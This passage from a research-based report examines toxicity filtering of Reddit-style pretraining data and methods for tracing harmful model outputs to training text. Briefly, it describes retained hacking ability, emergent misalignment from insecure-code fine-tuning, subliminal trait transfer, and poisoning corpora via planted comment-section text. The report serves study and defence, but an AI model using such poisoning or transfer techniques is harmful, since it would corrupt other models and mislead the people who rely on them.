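Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text the guardrails flagged. Dolma's classifier, for example, flagged a description of how to examine a wart, which one student wanted to keep for people with warts. Stranisci and colleagues chose more sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so these percentages are not general error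 rates. The students disagreed with each other on 15% of their judgements.

The filters probably missed some harmful text as well. Among about 257,000 sentences that no filter had flagged, MD-Judge put 2,948 in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups. But the students rejected most of the guardrails' decisions, so many of those sentences may be harmless.

### What developers do now

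Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training datasets. The reports describe eight approaches, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, blocked web addresses, human reviewers and unspecified safety policies. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, the reports mention no method for removing harmful text from the pretraining corpus, though the developers may have used one. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that developers have lost interest in careful pretraining filters and now rely more on post-training. Meta, for example, detected toxic text in Llama 3's corpus without removing it and used the information later in development. The newest models in the survey date from 2024, so the survey may not reflect the largest developers' current practice.

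Olmo 3 is newer and better documented. Its developers chose pretraining pages mainly by topic and quality. Ettinger and colleagues list rules for filtering the post-training examples, none of which concerns toxicity. The rules remove text with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning, excessive repetition, mentions of other AI developers, or Chinese political values in the reasoning.

A more recent case involves the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced this to security-related text in midtraining and security tasks in reinforcement learning, removed both, and kept the general coding tasks.

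Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

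Removing the topic doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept most of the ability. One likely reason is that writing an exploit depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. The removal also came late, since K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3 and inherited whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining.

The danger with hacking is what a model can do when asked, so 81% is still worrying. Toxicity is somewhat different because developers care more about insults a model writes unprompted. A filter could reduce those substantially even if the model could still write an insult on request.

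### Filtering early or correcting later

The best argument for filtering before training is that further fine-tuning can undo later corrections and bring toxic behaviour back. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them and, as Constantin notes, developers can't recall downloaded copies. It also matters for base models released without post-training.

One reason to keep harmful text and correct the model later is that mistakes are easier to fix. If a filter removes a dialect before pretraining, the developer has to retrain the model to restore it, whereas changing a guardrail takes much less work. Filtering may also make models less capable. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models were worse at recognising toxic text, and Li and colleagues found that models trained on some 4chan posts were easier to make polite.

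Correcting later does not avoid biased filtering, though. In the 2026 audit, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with C4's word list much more than with any other pretraining filter and, like the word list, flagged transgender people and women more often. A developer that drops the word list and adds one of these guardrails may move the bias from filtering the corpus to filtering conversations.

Developers can combine filtering with post-training. A moderate filter misses enough abuse that the model will still learn what abuse looks like, and post-training can then discourage the model from producing it. A very strict filter is easier to justify for an open-weight model than for an assistant that its developer can monitor and update.

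### Choices for a forum source

The simplest choice for a team with an archive of Reddit posts is to leave the whole archive out, but the evidence that this would help much is weak. Removing Reddit-linked pages had only a small effect in Longpre and colleagues' experiment, which did not test Reddit comments. Leaving the archive out would probably also weaken the model, since Soldaini and colleagues found that models trained on mixed sources, such as Dolma and the Pile, predicted varied kinds of text better than models trained on web pages alone. They didn't measure how much of that advantage came from Reddit.

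Dropping the worst communities is a sensible first step if the archive records each post's subreddit, because it takes few resources and doesn't penalise a dialect for its vocabulary. But such communities probably supplied only a minority of the toxic pages in OpenWebText, so the team would still have to deal with abuse in ordinary subreddits.

Filtering individual sentences has better experimental support. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the toxic sentences caused the harm, not Reddit's style, so a team can reasonably remove an insult and keep the advice around it. The team should check a sample of the removed text by hand and publish removal rates for different groups and dialects. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing such figures for word lists, and they would be useful for classifiers too.

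If the model also needs to recognise abuse, the most promising choice is to label toxic sentences and keep them as context without training the model to predict them, as Wang and colleagues did. Labelling mistakes also do less harm this way, because a harmless sentence wrongly labelled toxic stays in the corpus as context. So far the evidence comes from a model with only about a billion parameters.

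How well rewriting works depends on what the new text adds. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* found that polite paraphrases of toxic sentences did little to reduce stereotyping, whereas Sam and colleagues got safer models by adding explanations of why harmful passages were dangerous. Rewriting also requires another model to process every passage, and it obscures the text's provenance.

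## Can a harmful output be traced to the text that caused it?

Researchers can rarely trace a harmful output to one source. They can search a corpus for the same words, or estimate which training documents made the output more likely, but neither method proves that the model would have written something else without those documents. The direct test is to retrain the model without them. Researchers have done this with small models, and the clearest results come from experiments in which they planted the text that caused the output.

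Suppose a model ends sound advice about a cold radiator with "Anyone who pays a plumber for this is a moron," and a Reddit comment in its training data ends with the same sentence. The comment may have caused the insult, or the model may have learned to write such sentences from thousands of other pages.

### Searching the corpus for the same words

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute, searches everything an Olmo model learned from, including its post-training examples, for passages that match an answer word for word. For one model this means 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

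1. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that also appear in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence, or start or stop in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To judge this, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch. Three tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus give one in a million, while three much rarer tokens, at 0.01% each, give one in a trillion, so the tool prefers the second stretch.
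3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the prompt and answer as a whole.

This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. The tool is fast because its index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

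A match proves that the words were in the training data, which is useful for checking a fact or spotting a copied phrase, but not that the model got them from there. Liu and colleagues warn that the matched documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output. Many are only loosely related to the answer. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top five documents at 1.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

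The tool's results are especially misleading for common phrases. Suppose an insult appears in 1,000 training documents, 40 of them from Reddit. The tool picks ten, so about a third of users would see at least one Reddit thread beside the insult and might blame Reddit. The rest would see only other sites, although the corpus is the same.

Text matching also misses sources whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a 100-point measure of how highly the true source ranked. Each new name broke the match into short fragments that many other documents shared. A model that reworded the plumber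 insult as "only a fool would hire a plumber for that" would cause the same problem.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how an output's probability would change if a training document were given slightly more or less weight. The technique comes from classical statistics and long required too much computation to use on large models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model it had been applied to before was a vision model with 300 million.

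The score for one document and one output is

score = *g*_query · *H*⁻¹ · *g*_train

- *g*_train is the document's gradient. For each parameter, it gives the direction and strength of the change that would make the document's text more probable.
- *H* is the curvature. It measures how quickly the model's average error on the whole corpus grows as the parameters move away from their trained values. Where the curvature is high, the rest of the corpus strongly opposes any change, so one document can't move the model far. Multiplying by *H*⁻¹, the inverse of the curvature, allows for this.
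- *g*_query is the output's gradient, which gives the effect of each parameter on the log-probability of the output.

With only one parameter, the calculation is simple. Suppose the curvature is 2 and the gradient of the plumber insult is 0.6. A document with a gradient of 0.5 moves the parameter by 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, which changes the insult's log-probability by 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. A second document, with a gradient of −0.2, moves the parameter by −0.1 and has a score of −0.06. More weight on the first document therefore makes the insult likelier, and more weight on the second makes it less likely. (Some papers put a minus sign in front of the formula because they use the gradient of the document's error, which has the opposite sign.)

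These scores are rates of change with respect to a document's weight, which is one millionth in a corpus of a million documents. Deleting the first document would therefore lower the insult's log-probability by only 0.00000015. If the effects added up, deleting 100,000 documents like it would reduce the insult's probability by about 1.5%, from 1% to 0.985%. In a real model, billions of parameters contribute to the score, so one document can matter much more, especially if it contains rare wording, though its score must still be divided by the size of the corpus.

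The curvature is the hardest part to compute. For a model with a billion parameters, *H* is a table with a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers use approximations, but even these are slow. According to *IF-GUIDE*, scoring one billion tokens with Llama 3.2 1B takes 145 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At that rate, scoring a corpus the size of Dolma would take about 50 years. A smaller stand-in model and other shortcuts cut the time for a billion tokens to 7.5 hours.

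### Retraining without the source

Researchers can test the causal claim directly with an ablation, in which they retrain models with and without the suspected text and compare how often each produces the output. This does not require approximating the curvature of the loss.

The result of retraining depends partly on chance, because two models trained on identical data from different random starting points will behave differently. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) cautions that this makes even retraining an unreliable standard for judging other methods. Training many models addresses the problem but multiplies the computation required. To measure the effect of removing each of 50 training examples from a small version of GPT-2, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 random seeds, with one full model and 50 reduced models for each, or 2,550 training runs. *Where's the Indirect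 Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours of retraining to check its influence scores.

Removing a whole source from the training data takes far fewer training runs than removing documents one at a time. Longpre and colleagues removed OpenWebText2 this way, but they measured average toxicity over many prompts, which doesn't show where a particular generated sentence came from.

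The method works well if the cause is concentrated. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes training a small Qwen model to answer "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the made-up word "frobnitz". Nautiyal gave the model ten examples, then used reinforcement learning with a bonus for some of the responses that contained "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched set of runs, retraining without the responses that received the bonus reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other responses made no difference.

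Even so, chance had a large effect. In the main experiment, three runs with identical settings but different seeds produced the behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. If a researcher had trained one model with a suspected source and one without it, a gap of 60 points could have appeared from the difference in seeds alone.

### From one sentence to a behaviour

A single insult is often a poor starting point for tracing, because developers usually want to know why a model is insulting in general. Influence scores for the plumber sentence may be higher for pages about plumbing or with similar wording than for pages that taught the model to express contempt.

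*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by replacing the sentence with a direction in the model's activations. The researchers find a direction that corresponds to a behaviour such as sycophancy, for example by training a probe, as in activation steering. They then measure how strongly the model's activations on a test prompt point in that direction, and use the gradient of that measurement as *g*_query. The rest of the formula is essentially the same. A high score means that training on a document would push the model towards the behaviour, regardless of how the document expresses it.

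Researchers tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code, in which half of the examples were harmful. They then removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were. Concept Influence was the best of four methods on all four datasets. Results for Llama 3.1 8B and for sycophancy were mostly similar.

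Both the new method and ordinary influence functions took almost 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples, while the fastest simplification took 57 seconds. If Dolma's 378 million Reddit submissions and comments took as long per item on the same hardware, the new method would need about 14 years and the fastest simplification about 250 days. However, the fastest simplification leaves out the curvature and the gradients and only measures how strongly each document activates the chosen direction, so it is close to a classifier of the document's content. That can be good enough for cleaning a dataset, but it is weaker evidence about what the model learned from each document.

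The task was also easier in these experiments than it would be in pretraining, because half of the training examples were harmful ones that the researchers had added. In a web corpus, the relevant text may be a tiny share of the total, spread over millions of pages.

### How reliable are the scores?

The evidence is mixed for finding relevant text and poor for predicting what happens when somebody removes it.

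Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that includes a toxicity task. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary chatbot conversations and tested how well each tracing method ranked the unsafe ones first. In a harder version, they added safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of toxic requests. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random order would score about 0.01 or less.

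| Method | Ordinary conversations only | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal representations, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, which compares gradients, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Influence functions, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0.269 | 0.253 |

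The look-alikes hardly affected the safety classifiers but greatly reduced the scores of the attribution methods, which often confused a refusal with the abuse it was refusing. The same could happen with forum text, because a moderator's reply that quotes an insult to condemn it shares the insult's vocabulary and subject.

The comparison slightly favours safety classifiers, because the task measures how well a method finds unsafe text, which is what they are built to do. Attribution methods are meant to find text that changed the model, and that text may not look unsafe. But Jiao and colleagues did find that the unsafe examples made models behave worse, and that removing the 30 examples LESS ranked highest made them safer. So the scores are useful, but a good classifier would work better for anyone who only wants to remove toxic text.

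Gradients have a clearer advantage over word matching when wording is misleading. In a separate test of facts, Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training text, for example replacing Microsoft with Google, so that methods could not rely on shared words. With Llama 3.1 8B, a standard word-matching method found 31% of the relevant documents in its top 50, and a gradient-similarity method found 63%. Comparing the model's internal representations, which requires no gradients, also found 63%, although Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods beat the simpler ones.

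The most important test of whether high-scoring documents are to blame is to delete them and see if the model changes. *IF-GUIDE* ran this test on a small model trained on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. Removing the 10% of training examples with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model's perplexity 21% worse. Many high-scoring documents were full of punctuation and common words like "the", and giving each long document a single score hid the few toxic sentences in it.

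The paper's successful method scored individual tokens, subtracted their influence on non-toxic output, then selected 2% of the tokens and penalised the model for predicting them. This made models far less toxic, but a penalty is a stronger intervention than deletion, so the result doesn't show that the model would have been polite without those tokens in its training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the experiment leaves open whether a token classifier would have done as well with the same amount of compute.

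Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this partly to errors in approximating the curvature of the loss, and partly to fine-tuning that may stop before the model has converged, as the theory assumes it has. More fundamentally, they argue, a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily produce a matching change in its behaviour. Better approximations would not solve this third problem.

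More accurate methods reduce some of the error. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a related family of methods that follow training step by step. They compared the estimates with the actual effect of leaving one example out of one training step and repeating the rest. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rank correlation was between 0.16 and 0.33, where 1 would mean that the estimates ranked the examples perfectly. The standard estimates assume a simpler training algorithm than developers normally use. Correcting this raised the correlation to between 0.28 and 0.67 for Llama, and from at most 0.48 to at least 0.73 for GPT-2.

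The remaining errors grew with the size of each training step and the amount of training after the example. This is a problem for anyone investigating pretraining, because a Reddit thread may have appeared hundreds of thousands of steps before training ended.

A high influence score can also identify an example whose editing would change a model's behaviour, without being good evidence that the original text caused that behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether four models admit that they can't answer a question. They selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest influence scores, including a request for the social security number of "Alice from Wonderland". Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their answers with admissions of ignorance,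 or with confident replies, changed the models' behaviour much more than making the same changes to random examples.

An attribution score sometimes measures something other than which text caused the output. In his planted experiment, Nautiyal ranked training steps by gradient size alone, without any information about "QZXBT". This control found the responsible steps at 4.2 to 4.5 times the rate expected by chance. It matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs, which makes the attribution methods' results less impressive than they would have looked on their own.

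Different methods also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, internal states, text embeddings or shared words. It tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Rankings from gradients and from text embeddings were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth warn that somebody acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A company could do this to support a claim that Reddit was, or was not, the source of a harmful output.

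*Under the Influence* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It compared models trained with and without the text relevant to particular facts and grammatical rules, and concludes that influence scores are closely connected to what a model learned from that text. Facts and grammar may be easier to trace than rudeness, though, because researchers can identify the relevant sentences more precisely.

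### Why researchers can rarely name one source

The most common obstacle is that many documents teach the same thing. One of the grammatical tests in *Under the Influence* concerns words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative or a question. A model trained on all the text scored 73.1%, and one trained without the relevant text scored 67.7%. Guessing would score about 50%, so removing the text left most of the ability intact. Insults are at least as widespread. If a developer removed every Reddit thread containing the insult "moron", a model could still learn the word and its usual targets from newspaper comments, novels and film scripts.

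Sycophancy seems to be similarly spread out. Nautiyal cites a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues in which it came from a whole set of preference examples rather than any single one, so filtering it out would have removed much of the data.

Adding up the scores of single documents doesn't solve this because, as Matlin and colleagues point out, a group's effect can differ from the sum of its members' scores. For example, two copies of the same insult may each score near zero because deleting one leaves the other, even though deleting both changes the model. The scores for millions of Reddit comments could therefore add up to much less than the effect of removing Reddit from the training data.

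Post-training further weakens the link between corpus and output. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, then gave them ordinary instruction training. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

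Copying and rewriting hide where text came from. People paste Reddit comments into blogs, and news sites quote them. If a developer removes duplicates and keeps the blog's copy, the provenance record will name the blog, not Reddit. Rewriting, as with Olmo 3's flashcards, can remove even the wording someone would need to search for the original.

A website's name can also be misleading about who wrote the text on it. Graf and colleagues showed in simulations that text planted in public comment sections can get through collection and filtering into a training corpus. Text recorded as coming from a respected newspaper may therefore include a paragraph that the newspaper didn't write.

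For most commercial models, outsiders cannot investigate which training text caused a harmful output. OLMoTrace works for Olmo because the Allen Institute publishes the corpus. Influence functions need both the corpus and the model's parameters, and retraining needs the corpus, the training code and a great deal of computing power. An outsider can search an open corpus for a commercial model's words, but a match only proves that the words were on the web.

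### Traits that leave no visible trace

In some experiments, models picked up a behaviour from training text that had no apparent connection to it, which researchers call subliminal learning. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* describes a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, in which researchers told GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to owls and trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for models trained on numbers from a neutral GPT-4.1. Violent tendencies also passed from one model to another in this way.

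Text matching can't detect such a cause, because the numbers contain no references to owls. For the same reason, a person reading the corpus would see nothing wrong with it, and a toxicity filter would not flag it.

The effect may be much more limited than it first appeared. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in open-weight models trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions that came before each conversation. In one test, Qwen2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none.

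Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation applies to GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the explanation does apply, subliminal learning is unlikely to matter much in ordinary pretraining, which trains all the parameters. The main experiments also used two copies of the same model, so they don't show that the effect occurs with text written by Reddit users. The risk is greater with synthetic text, which OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. Under some conditions, a developer could remove every hostile sentence that an older model wrote and still pass on that model's hostility.

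### Testing the claim "Reddit made the model say this"

Suppose the assistant that insulted people who hire plumbers has a fully public corpus, and that money is no obstacle. To show that Reddit was responsible, an investigator would need:

1. **A repeatable output.** This means the exact prompt, model version and settings, with search switched off, and a count of how often the insult appears when the model answers the same prompt many times.
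2. **A precise meaning of "Reddit".** The claim could refer to users' comments, to pages they linked to, to votes used as a reward, or to questions rewritten from threads. Each would need its own test.
3. **Proof of presence.** Provenance records must show that the relevant text came from Reddit, and a search of the corpus must look for copies and close paraphrases from other sites.
4. **Models trained without it.** The investigator should train several models with the Reddit text and several without it, from different random starting points, and give them all the same post-training.
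5. **A fair replacement.** The models without Reddit should receive the same amount of other informal writing. Otherwise the difference could come from having less text, or less conversation of any kind.

If retraining is too expensive, the investigator could use influence scores in place of the fourth and fifth items, but would have to choose the method before seeing its results, confirm the results with a different kind of method, and include a control such as gradient size. The investigator should also run a smaller retraining experiment to check that the scores predict what happens when the text is removed. Matlin and colleagues stress that removing a document, giving it less weight and replacing a whole source are different interventions, so evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to another. For example, a high score for one comment would not show how the model would behave if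 it had been trained without Reddit.

Even a successful test could show only that Reddit comments made the insult more likely, not that they caused the one the user saw. Suppose models trained with Reddit comments produce the insult in 400 of 10,000 answers, and models trained with other forum text produce it in 300. The comments would make the insult a third more likely and account for about 100 of the 400 cases, but nobody could tell whether the user's case was among them.

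If the insult instead fell from 400 answers to two or three, blaming Reddit would be reasonable. The investigator could then remove smaller and smaller parts of the Reddit text to look for a particular subreddit or thread. This search is most likely to succeed with something rare and specific, such as an invented fact or an unusual phrase that appears nowhere else. For a common insult, the effect of each removal would probably become too small to measure long before the search reached a single comment.
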